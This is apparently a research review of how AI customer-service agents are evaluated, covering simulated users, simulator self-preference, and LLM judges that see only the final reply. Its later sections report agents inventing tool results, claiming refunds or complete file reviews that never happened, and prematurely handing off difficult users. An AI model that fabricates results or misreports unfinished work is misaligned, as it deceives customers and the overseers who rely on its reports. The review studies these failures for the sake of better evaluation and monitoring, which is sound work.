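If a difficult simulated user doesn't state its request, every agent would fail, however capable it is. Shim and colleagues therefore divided each goal into pieces of information and had a model track which ones the user had passed on. If the user tried to leave early, the program made it supply the rest. Another model checked the finished conversations, and the researchers reran any that were missing something essential.

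Five agents attempted 157 τ-bench tasks four times with each kind of user:

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
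| GPT-4.1 nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Digressions reduced the agents' successes the most, by an average of 29.1% across τ-bench and MultiWOZ, a second set of tasks about booking restaurants, hotels and transport. Agents that got into small talk more often failed to make the booking at all. When users requested unavailable services, some agents reread the same tool descriptions repeatedly, and Qwen3-235B invented results for tool calls it had never made. Agents apologized repeatedly to impatient users, which used up the 30 steps allowed for each task. A higher limit might have reduced that effect.

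Real customers can be difficult in more than one way at once, and the effects add up. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate on τ-bench barely dropped when users were only impatient, but it fell from 45.5% to 33.8% when they were both impatient and prone to digress.

The researchers left out eight τ-bench tasks in which the correct action is to transfer the customer to a human. Agents transferred difficult users too often, so they would have passed those tasks by giving up.

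Agents trained only with cooperative users can also do worse with difficult ones. Shim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model only on successful conversations with cooperative users. It then succeeded 91.6% of the time with cooperative users but 61.2% of the time with users who asked for unavailable services. Adding the four difficult kinds of user to the training data raised success with users who asked for unavailable services to 85.7%, without lowering success with cooperative users.

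These experiments show that an agent's success can depend on the user being cooperative, but not how much a developer should subtract from a score. The researchers didn't measure how often real customers behave in these ways or have people attempt the tasks. Nine reviewers found this simulator more realistic than a simpler one about 70% of the time, but that doesn't establish how closely it matches real customers.

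### Telling the simulator to be less helpful

The simpler simulator in that comparison was a model whose prompt described the difficult behaviour, and it was usually easier for the agent to serve. When users were supposed to digress and send incomplete messages, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 87.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with this simulator, compared with 76.1% when separate programs and models enforced the behaviour.

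Prompting can also reduce one difference between simulated users and people while increasing another. On 50 tasks, the User-Sim Index team told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the simulated user showed no more emotion than before. Its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues added a single instruction to use polite phrases sparingly, the simulator moved closer to speakers of African American Vernacular English and to Indian and Kenyan participants, but further from speakers of Standard American English and from Nigerians.

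Another approach is to train a model on what real users wrote. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), reports that Naous and colleagues did this and that assistants performed much worse with the resulting simulated users, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative ones had hidden. But a lower score doesn't by itself show that a simulator is realistic. UserLM-8B, a model of this type, was among the four specialised simulators with which the GPT-5.2 agent did worse than with people, yet it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

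### Using a different model family for the user

The available results don't suggest that collusion goes away when the agent and the simulated user are models from different companies, though that seems a natural fix if similar training causes it.

A shared model family does not seem to be the main reason some simulated users produce higher scores. In *Lost in Simulation*, the GPT-4o agent did better with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Kimi K2 Thinking as the user than with GPT-4o. In UserProxyBench, the GPT-5.5 agent scored lowest with another GPT model as the user. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, tested four agents in three τ²-bench domains with three simulated users. The choice of user moved scores by up to 23.7 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 as the user produced the highest score in all twelve combinations of agent and domain, although none of the agents was a Claude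 model. Those higher scores may not come from leniency alone, because a user that follows its brief more reliably also causes fewer failures of its own.

The calibration errors in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* don't settle whether there is a model-family effect. With the GPT-5.2 agent, the average error in the main table is 0.26 for the five newer GPT simulated users and 0.20 for the six Claude ones, which would fit such an effect. But in the appendix table, both averages are 0.12.

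An agent can also adapt to a simulated user from another model family. In an exploratory experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two copies of a small Qwen agent, one with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the customer and one with the larger gpt-oss-120b. Partway through training, each copy did better than the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 points with gpt-oss-20b and 8.8 points with gpt-oss-120b. The experiment had only one training run of each kind and 34 test tasks, but it suggests that testing an agent with a different simulated user from the one in its training is a sensible precaution.

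The strongest reason to simulate users with a different model family from the agent's is to avoid favouritism. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, tested how well 15 models handle emotional conversations, using a simulated user whose changing mood determines the score. They used two simulators from different families, and each gave its own model a higher score than the other simulator did. Developers can avoid this bias by not using the same model as both the agent and the simulated customer. However, the simulated user in EIBench is also the grader, so the bias may be smaller in tests where a program grades the agent by checking a database.

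There is too little evidence for a firm conclusion about agents that use tools. A proper test would pair agents from several model families with simulated users from the same families and with people, on the same tasks. Each of these studies has only part of that design. Until someone runs the full test, using a simulated user from a different family than the agent's is an easy safeguard against self-preference, but it doesn't replace a comparison with people.

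### Whether easy users still rank agents correctly

Developers who mainly want to know which of two agents is better can argue that easy simulated users still let them compare the two. If an easy user adds ten points to every agent's score, the ranking stays the same.

There is good evidence that agents' rankings hold across different users when the agents are far apart in performance. Shim and colleagues found that their five agents ranked in the same order with every kind of user, on both τ-bench and MultiWOZ. *Rufus-Air* found rankings more stable than scores. In EIBench, the two simulators' rankings agreed at 0.93, where 1 is an identical order, once the self-scored models were removed.

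Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two simulators can share the same mistake. The EIBench rankings agreed with a ranking based on human preferences at only 0.82 and 0.70. Zhou and colleagues compared simulators' rankings of agents with the satisfaction of real users, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of agents in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best simulator scored 0.67 and put about one pair in six in the wrong order. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.44 and put more than one pair in four in the wrong order.

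Easy simulated users do not help every agent equally. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1 mini led Qwen3-235B by 14.9 points with cooperative users and by 32.0 points with users who digressed. Two agents that score equally with cooperative users could therefore perform very differently in service, and a developer might choose between them on price alone. The ranking can even reverse, as it did for the two Qwen agents when the other gpt-oss model played the customer. A simulated user that favours one agent can also change the ranking.

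A company can't learn from a correct ranking alone whether its best agent is good enough. If a refund desk requires 75% success before launch, an agent that scores 77.8% with a simulated user but 63.6% with people would qualify only on the simulated score. The researchers who measured that gap recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people attempt a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

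## Checking a simulated user before trusting its scores

A developer can check whether a simulated user follows its brief, behaves like people, and ranks agents as people would. The fidelity score in UserProxyBench covers the first check, and the User-Sim Index mostly covers the second. Two cases from Zhou and colleagues show that a simulator can do well on one check and badly on another. Their simulated users replay real sessions in which someone asked an agent to make something, such as an app or a game.

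In one session, a person wanted a voice assistant whose speech models could run on an ordinary processor. The agent suggested two models, and the language model that later wrote the simulated user's brief listed both as requirements. A simulated user that insisted on them would follow its brief but misrepresent the person, who never asked for those models.

In another session, the user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. When the researchers replayed it, one agent delivered image files for the logo and banner, while another wrote only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Its short, casual messages read much like a person's, but its verdicts would not help a developer choose between the agents.

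### Ten ways to damage a simulated user

The metrics that developers use to check simulated users may themselves miss some flaws. Zhou and colleagues, of the University of California, Los Angeles and the company Arena, tested for this by deliberately damaging simulated users, much as mutation testing damages an agent to check a test suite.

For each real session, a model writes a profile of the person's goal, requirements, writing style and reasons for stopping. In the control replay, GPT-5.6 Terra plays this person with a new agent, starting from the original opening message and files. The damaged replay uses the same session and agent but changes one thing about the simulated user. The researchers scored both replays with metrics adapted from three published suites. SimulatorArena compares the simulated user's writing and interaction style with the real person's, VISTA checks consistency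 with the profile, and SWE-Together checks, among other things, how many of the real person's requests come up again.

| Damage | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises it more warmly | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Stays critical because the original agent annoyed the person | Caught | Caught | Caught |
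| Approval of broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Premature stop | Leaves after about half the original number of messages | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in its first two messages | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Altered goal | Wants something similar but different in one decisive way | Missed | Caught | Missed |
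| Removed constraints | Has no list of firm requirements | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Changed persona | Writes in a contrasting style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses faults and proposes fixes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Language switch | Writes Chinese instead of English, or English instead of another language | Caught | Caught | Missed |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten, and VISTA caught five.

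### What counts as catching the damage

For each pair of replays, the researchers subtract the damaged replay's score from the control's:

d = score of control − score of damaged replay

If a metric gives the control 0.80 and the damaged replay 0.70, d is 0.10. The metric detects the damage if the 95% confidence interval for the average d lies entirely above zero. Some metrics describe groups of users, so Zhou and colleagues also drew 100 sessions at random, compared the two groups' scores, and repeated this 200 times. A metric passes this second test if the 2.5th percentile of the differences is above zero, which means the control group scored higher in nearly every draw. A suite counts as detecting a kind of damage if any of its metrics passes either test.

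This rule is generous. SWE-Together counts as detecting the removed constraints because one metric fell by an average of 0.018, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.035. On that metric, the control beat the damaged replay in only 52% of pairs, counting each tie as half a win.

The rule also favours suites with many metrics. If a kind of damage had no effect, each metric would still meet the rule by chance about 2.5% of the time. A suite with eight independent metrics would then produce a false detection in 1 − 0.975⁸, or 18%, of cases. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but VISTA's count may be the lowest partly because it has only three metrics.

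### Favouritism and broken work

Running all three suites would have caught every kind of damage except favouritism. A simulated user that favours one agent can keep the right goal, requirements and writing style, so the favouritism shows only when someone compares its verdicts on different agents. SimulatorArena uses the simulated user's ratings to rank agents, but favouritism lowered agreement with the reference ranking by only 0.03, and the confidence interval included zero.

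When Zhou and colleagues combined each suite's metrics into one score, simulated users told to accept broken work usually scored higher than the controls. They did so in 66% of pairs with SimulatorArena, 63% with VISTA and 71% with SWE-Together, and in practically every comparison of whole groups. A developer who kept only the simulated users with the best combined scores would therefore tend to keep those that accept broken work.

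The individual metrics may explain this. SWE-Together treats fewer corrections and less frustration as better, which makes sense for judging an agent but rewards a simulated user who never complains. SimulatorArena counts as catching the approval of broken work because its writing-style score fell by 0.10, even though its interaction rating rose by 1.02 in the same replays.

People didn't do much better when they read the conversations. Raters who saw a control and a damaged replay side by side picked out the damaged one 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They reached 66% when the damage was a simulated user approving broken work. The human study has problems. The two raters gave the same answer for only 10% of the pairs with a language switch, which should be obvious, so they may have understood the task differently. Still, a developer who reads a few conversations and finds them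 natural has learned little about whether the simulated user is any good.

### A suite with three levels

Zhou and colleagues then built a suite of their own, which has three parts:

- **Ranking agreement:** A model labels the simulated user's reactions to each agent. The agent gains a point when the user accepts its work or ends the session, and loses one when the user corrects or rejects its work. The suite compares the resulting ranking of agents with a reference ranking based on real users.
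- **Population-level fidelity:** The suite compares simulated and real users as groups. It looks at what kinds of message they send, how long and varied the messages are, how much more often they react negatively after an error, and how much of the task information comes from them.
- **Trace-level fidelity:** A model checks whether each replay keeps the original person's goal, requirements and persona.

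This suite detected all ten kinds of damage. It detected favouritism from a 0.04 drop in ranking agreement (interval 0.02 to 0.08).

The perfect result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same researchers designed both the damage and the suite, and they sorted the ten kinds of damage by the three levels the suite measures. Another team could probably think of damage the suite would miss. The detection rule is also generous. The suite gets credit for noticing premature stops because one trace-level metric scored the control as better in 56% of pairs, yet its population-level score rose when users stopped early. The undamaged simulator talked for longer than real people do, so cutting its conversations short made them more lifelike.

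The new suite can also give a group of simulated users a higher score when some of them accept broken work. When half the users in a group were damaged in this way, the group's population-level score beat an undamaged group's in about three out of four comparisons. The score favoured the undamaged group only when every user in the other group was damaged.

None of the suites is much use for discarding individual bad runs. Zhou and colleagues pooled five kinds of damage and set a cutoff that 5% of the damaged replays passed. With the best metric, which came from their own suite, only 10% of the control replays passed the same cutoff, so a developer would have to discard nine good runs in ten to remove nearly all the bad ones.

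The new suite's judges are also open to dispute. In another YouTube session, the real user settled on a channel about alternate history, while the simulated user chose one about internet mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave the simulated user full marks for keeping the goal, but the new suite's judge recorded a major departure from it. However, the real user had no topic in mind at the start and seems to have picked one that the agent proposed. If a different agent had proposed other topics, the real user might well have chosen differently.

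### Six simulators on 351 real sessions

Zhou and colleagues used the suite to compare six simulators on 351 sessions from 348 people. Three use the researchers' own profiles with different models playing the user, and two follow the published methods of SimulatorArena and τ²-bench. The sixth is MIMESIS-9B, a small model that Phan, Huynh and colleagues trained to play users (*MIMESIS*, 2026).

| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Population level | Trace level | Overall |
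|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' profiles, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Researchers' profiles, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Researchers' profiles, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator leads in all three parts. Terra is best at keeping each person's goal, requirements and persona, but it puts code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users do. In one session, a real user complained that a game overlay was "just like not updating". Terra, playing that user, told the agent which function calls to fix. An agent that can't find its own bugs would look better with Terra than with the real user.

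The overall score is the geometric mean of the three parts, and the one-point gap at the top is little help in choosing a simulator. Ranking agreement matters most to a developer choosing between agents, and SimulatorArena leads on it. That lead is also uncertain, because nine agents make only 36 pairs and SimulatorArena puts four more of them in the right order than the Sonnet 5 simulator does.

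The reference ranking has weaknesses too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users, so any systematic mistake in its labels affects both rankings. The formula also counts ending a session as a sign of satisfaction, although people sometimes leave because they are frustrated.

### Giving the simulated user a phone

A developer whose metrics reveal a bad simulated user needs ways to build a better one. Barres and colleagues tried to prevent errors in τ²-bench by tying the simulated user to its environment. The simulated telecom customer has a mock phone with 15 tools that read its state and 15 that change it. If the agent asks what the status bar shows, the model playing the customer can call a tool and report the result instead of making up an answer. The tools return only what a person could read on the screen. The customer is supposed to use the tools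 when the agent asks, not to solve the problem alone.

To measure the effect, two annotators reviewed each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. They looked for breaches of the instructions, misuse of tools, and unnatural or inconsistent replies. They called an error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, and benign otherwise.

| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | Total |
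|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

The drop in total errors is too large to be chance. The drop in critical errors could be, since it amounts to three telecom conversations against six in retail. (The caption of the paper's table says that telecom had no critical errors, but the table itself lists these three.)

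The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the phone, because the telecom tasks differ from the others in subject and design. A fairer test would give airline or retail customers tools of their own and count the errors again. Barres and colleagues say they haven't tried this.

The division into critical and benign errors has no category for mistakes by the simulated user that help an agent pass. A critical error is defined as one that makes the agent fail, so it can only lower the pass rate. Annotators would have to label a mistake such as disclosing information too early as benign. The 10% to 34% of conversations with benign errors may therefore include many that inflate the score, but the paper doesn't report how many.

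Giving a simulated user a mock phone doesn't guarantee accurate reports either. Barres and colleagues write in their announcement of the benchmark that the simulator won't contradict itself about the network's status, but the phone supplies a true answer only if the simulator checks it. Jain and Sandhu's simulated customers sometimes reported changes they had never made. A program can catch such false claims by comparing them with the tool calls.

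The same idea could work at the refund desk. Omar's brief could leave out the purchase date and give him a mock mailbox containing the order confirmation, with instructions to open that email only when the agent asks for the date. He probably couldn't then mention the 45 days in his first message unless the model playing him opened the email too soon.

### Training a simulator to be as difficult as people

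Tools make a simulated customer more accurate, but an accurate customer can still be too easy to serve. Barres and colleagues also gave some telecom customers a persona, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. Agents did worse with her than with a patient office administrator. But they tended to do no better, and sometimes did worse, with customers who had no persona than with the librarian, so describing a customer as difficult doesn't predictably make the test harder.

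Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, trained the difficulty into the model. They started with ordinary Qwen3.5 models and proceeded in three steps:

1. The model learned to predict the human's next message in 21.2 million examples from conversations.
2. It trained on 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. It learned to write a private thought before each message, which the agent never sees.
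3. It practised on 24 simulation tasks and received a reward for good performances. One task was customer support with 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never stated, adding requirements halfway through, or insisting on something after the agent has explained that the policy forbids it.

For the customer support task, a model scores each conversation on whether the user shows the assigned behaviour (e), whether it comes at a suitable moment (p), whether it seems natural (n), and whether the user stays consistent with the facts of the case (c). The reward is

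r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

and the program halves it if the simulated user describes the behaviour instead of showing it. A third of the examples ask for no difficult behaviour, so the model also learns to play ordinary customers. The weights put difficulty well ahead of accuracy. If all four scores use the same scale, a user that gets everything right except the facts of the case still earns 90% of the reward.

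Phan and colleagues compared how often an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded with different simulated users. On τ-bench, they report a success rate of 63.6% with people and between 82.4% and 84.4% when three leading general-purpose models played the user. Untrained Qwen3.5 models made the task too hard and lowered the rate by about 15 points. With simulators trained for the role, the rate stayed within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

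The human figure needs checking, because it is identical to the rate that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measured for an agent built on the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took it from there, part of the roughly 20-point gap comes from a stronger agent rather than easier users. Even if the average rates match, the agent may fail in different conversations with simulated users than with people.

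Some evidence suggests that the difficulty is useful for training agents. Phan and colleagues trained one agent with MIMESIS-9B as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered. The agent trained with MIMESIS-9B did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1 for the other agent. But all nine were language models, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would serve people better.

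Phan and colleagues report that MIMESIS-9B also beat the leading general-purpose models on four existing benchmarks for simulated users, but it came last of the six simulators that Zhou and colleagues compared. It did as well as the τ²-bench simulator at the population level but was the worst at keeping each person's goal and requirements, which is consistent with a reward that gives the facts so little weight. The setting may have disadvantaged it, because the sessions were about building apps and documents, and MIMESIS-9B saw only the agent's messages, while Zhou and colleagues' own simulators could also inspect the files.

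## Judges that read only the agent's final message

The agent at the refund desk can pay Dana her $54 without running the eligibility check and still end with the same message as after a correct run. A reply-only judge sees only her request and that message, so it receives identical text in both cases.

Developers have practical reasons to use such a judge anyway. A state check requires someone to write down the correct final data for every scenario, and a judge of the full trajectory has to read much more. In Mohammadi's experiment, the same model took 3.5 seconds per run when it read only the request and the final message, and 10.4 seconds when it checked every step.

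### A limit that holds for every model

Let q be the customer's request and m the agent's final message. A reply-only judge flags a run as faulty with some probability f(q, m), which can be anything from 0 to 1 but depends on nothing else. Now take a correct run and make a copy with a fault that leaves m unchanged. Then

chance of flagging the faulty run − chance of flagging the correct run = f(q, m) − f(q, m) = 0

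**Paired discrimination** measures this difference over many such pairs:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the same runs flagged without the fault

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags runs at random, or flags all of them, scores about 0. If no fault affects the final message, the expected difference is zero for every pair and therefore for the average. A more capable model or a better prompt would change f, but the two terms would still cancel.

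*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses the same kind of measure for models that check whether an answer relies on a rule no longer in force. The paper subtracts false alarms because a reviewer that flags every answer catches every fault but is useless.

The limit doesn't apply to a judge that can query the database, or to faults that change the message. It also applies only to paired runs. In a mixed set of real runs, a reply-only judge could do better than chance if the agent tended to skip the check on certain kinds of request. The judge would then be guessing from the kind of request, without any evidence that a fault had occurred.

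### Four hundred runs with known faults

Mohammadi's refund desk produces these pairs automatically. After the desk's script handles a case correctly, a program changes one step and reruns the calls in a fresh copy of the environment, so the tool results are what the changed calls actually return. This applies the idea behind mutation testing to the judge. The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults.

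The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, an open model small enough to run on a workstation. As a reply-only judge, it received the desk's procedure, the request and the final message. It was instructed to report a fault only if the message itself contained a reason to, and not to treat the unseen steps as evidence of failure. As a step-checking judge, it received the full trajectory and was instructed to check each step in order.

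| Injected fault | Final message | Flagged by reply-only judge | Δ, reply-only | Δ, step-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Unchanged | 34% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Unchanged | 34% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Pays without the eligibility check | Unchanged | 74% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Pays a sum other than the authorised one | Unchanged | 76% | 0 | +1.00 |
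| Stops before paying or escalating | "I am looking into this" | 100% | +0.66 | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise | One extra sentence | 50% | +0.16 | +0.18 |

The values of Δ come from the 251 faulty runs whose correct counterparts were also in the test set. Four types of fault leave the final message unchanged. In all 151 pairs with these faults, the reply-only judge gave both runs the same verdict, confidence and explanation. It also flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faulty runs of these four types and none of the correct runs.

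### How recall misleads

The share of faulty runs that a judge flags is its **recall**. The reply-only judge flags 74% of the runs in which the agent paid a refund without the eligibility check, but it would have flagged those same runs even if the agent had done the check. A developer who tested the judge only on faulty runs could mistake it for a decent safeguard.

The judge's verdicts depended on the kind of case. Among the correct runs, it flagged 23 of 34 refunds, 10 of 16 escalations for orders that the shop had already refunded, and none of the 50 other escalations. The program can delete the eligibility check or change the sum only where a refund is due, and the judge flagged most refunds even when they were correct. The program can put the other two faults with an unchanged message into any case, including the kinds that the judge never flags, so recall on them was lower. The gap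 between 34% and 76% therefore reflects where the program placed the faults.

Recall can change even when the judge's input stays the same. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four faults fell to 20–26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

The reply-only judge detects faults, whether serious or harmless, only when they change the agent's final message. It flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong payment or a missing escalation, and 45% of those that left the outcome correct, but it also flagged many of the correct counterparts. Subtracting those flags leaves 39 and 5 percentage points, all from the two faults that change the message.

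A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest recall in the experiment. When instructed to check each step, it flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs.

False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Let p be the share of runs that are faulty, R the judge's recall and A the share of correct runs it flags. Its **precision**, the share of its flags that are right, is

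precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)A)

The reply-only judge's recall over all six faults was 61.3%. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, the judge would flag about 31 of those 50, along with about 314 of the 950 correct runs. Its precision would be 31/345, or about 9%, which is only a little better than the 5% expected from picking runs at random. The judge would also pass about 19 of the 50 faulty runs.

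In the test set, where three-quarters of the runs are faulty, 85% of the same judge's flags were right. That percentage would be much lower in live traffic, where faults are rarer.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, if 5% of all runs were faulty, 55% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

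### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The two judges had different instructions as well as different evidence. To separate the effects, Mohammadi tested all four combinations and published predictions beforehand. This is the paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the message unchanged:

| What the judge sees | Asked to judge the final message | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
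| Request and final message | 0 | −0.01 |
| Every step and the final message | +0.69 | +1.00 |

The −0.01 comes from one pair in which the model gave different verdicts on identical input. Asking a judge to check the agent's steps doesn't help if the judge can't see them.

When the judge could see the agent's steps, the question it was asked did affect which failures it caught. The judge that was asked only about the message still flagged all 100 refunds paid without the check or in the wrong amount, but it caught only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 redundant lookups. A developer who starts sending the judge full trajectories should therefore also rewrite its prompt.

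### Invented promises in the final message

Both judges did poorly when the program added an invented promise to the final message of an otherwise correct run, though even a reply-only judge can read that message. Of the four promises tested, the step-checking judge caught a voucher offered as an apology all 8 times, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

In one case, the agent's final message ended by saying that it had also cancelled a subscription linked to the order, but no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of its 41 explanations for passing an invented promise, the judge mentioned the promise and accepted it.

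When the judge was asked to focus on the message but still shown the steps, paired discrimination on these faults rose from +0.18 to +0.26, an increase that could be due to chance. Running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the three runs mostly missed the same promises. A separate check that compares each claim in the message with the tool results might work better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

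### One refund desk and two small models

The zero for unchanged messages follows from what the judge is given, so it applies to any judge that reads only the reply. The other figures come from one mock refund desk and two small models, and a stronger model might well notice an invented subscription. The result on promises comes from only four sentences.

The artificial faults make the reply-only judge's task harder than it would often be with real agents. In 75 of the 200 faulty runs with an unchanged message, the agent paid more than the authorised sum, but the message still gave the authorised sum. A real agent would probably have named the sum it paid. Mohammadi also ran Qwen2.5 14B as a real agent, and it named the sum it paid in all 20 of its refund messages. The experimenter chose the proportion of faults that don't show in the message, two-thirds here, so it is not an estimate for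 real agents.

That real agent handled 60 cases, and a program found 13 of the runs faulty, all because the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6. Of the other 47 runs, the reply-only judge flagged 18 and the step-checking judge 4. Most of the faulty runs that the step-checking judge missed ended with an answer that read like a resolution, which the artificial early stops never did. The sample is small, the same model was agent and judge, and the program can't detect invented promises or redundant lookups. Even so, the step-checking judge clearly did worse on these runs than on the artificial early stops, where its record was near-perfect.

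### Claims of success that the database contradicts

**False success** occurs when an agent says that it has finished a task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that reports a $686 refund to the customer's card when the database has no record of one. During a test, comparing the database with its expected state would reveal the missing refund. After launch, there is no expected state to compare with, so companies often ask a language model whether the agent succeeded.

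Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models from τ²-bench's public leaderboard, and 1,730 of those runs had failed. A program sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's final message. It labelled a run a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been", and an honest failure if the message contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or announced a transfer to a human. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

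| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failures. False successes made up about 10% of all runs in airline and retail. By model, they ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often inferred in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

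In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the simulated customer has a mock phone. Advani suggests that false success is rare there because someone other than the agent can check the result. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one domain, whose tasks also differ from those in the others.

A second set of runs did not have to be sorted by phrases, because the agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. These runs used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps such as email and payments. Two of the four agent designs always recorded success, so Advani excluded them. The other two recorded success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were wrong. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

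The τ²-bench labels are less certain than they appear in the table, because a failed run can end with a true statement. If an agent makes the refund, forgets the exchange and closes with "your refund has been processed", the program labels the run a false success. According to Barres and colleagues, a τ²-bench task can also check what the agent told the user and which actions it took, so a run can fail even when the database is right. The benchmark's expected answer can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which the user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but failed because the expected answer, $1,628, included the cancelled flights.

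A human reviewer agreed with the program on 91.5% of 200 labels, which supports the sorting by phrases. But the reviewer was asked to classify how the agent had closed the conversation, not to check each claim against the database, so the true rate of false success is probably somewhat lower than the rate in the table.

### False claims by newer agents

More recent models also make false claims about their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and report how they had done it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

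Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates don't apply to agents in general.

Agents may make false claims partly because of what their tools return. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents made up results in up to 38% of cases when a tool returned partial data, but mostly admitted failure when a tool refused outright. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training also contributes. If the grader in training can't tell finished work from a convincing report of it, an agent that admits a gap may get a lower reward than one that hides it. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, using judges that read only the final message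 in training encourages false claims that those judges can't detect.

### Language models as judges of false success

Advani tested five models as judges on about 95 false successes and 105 real successes from τ²-bench. Even in the basic version, the judges read the whole conversation, including tool calls and results, rather than only the final message. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a judge is more suspicious of a randomly chosen false success than of a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

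| Judge | Whole record | Without the final message | Without any agent messages | With the official task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

Telling the judges to work through a checklist, or to go through the conversation turn by turn, didn't help either. The most surprising result is in the last column, where the scores hardly moved even though a judge could in principle have compared the agent's actions with those listed in the specification.

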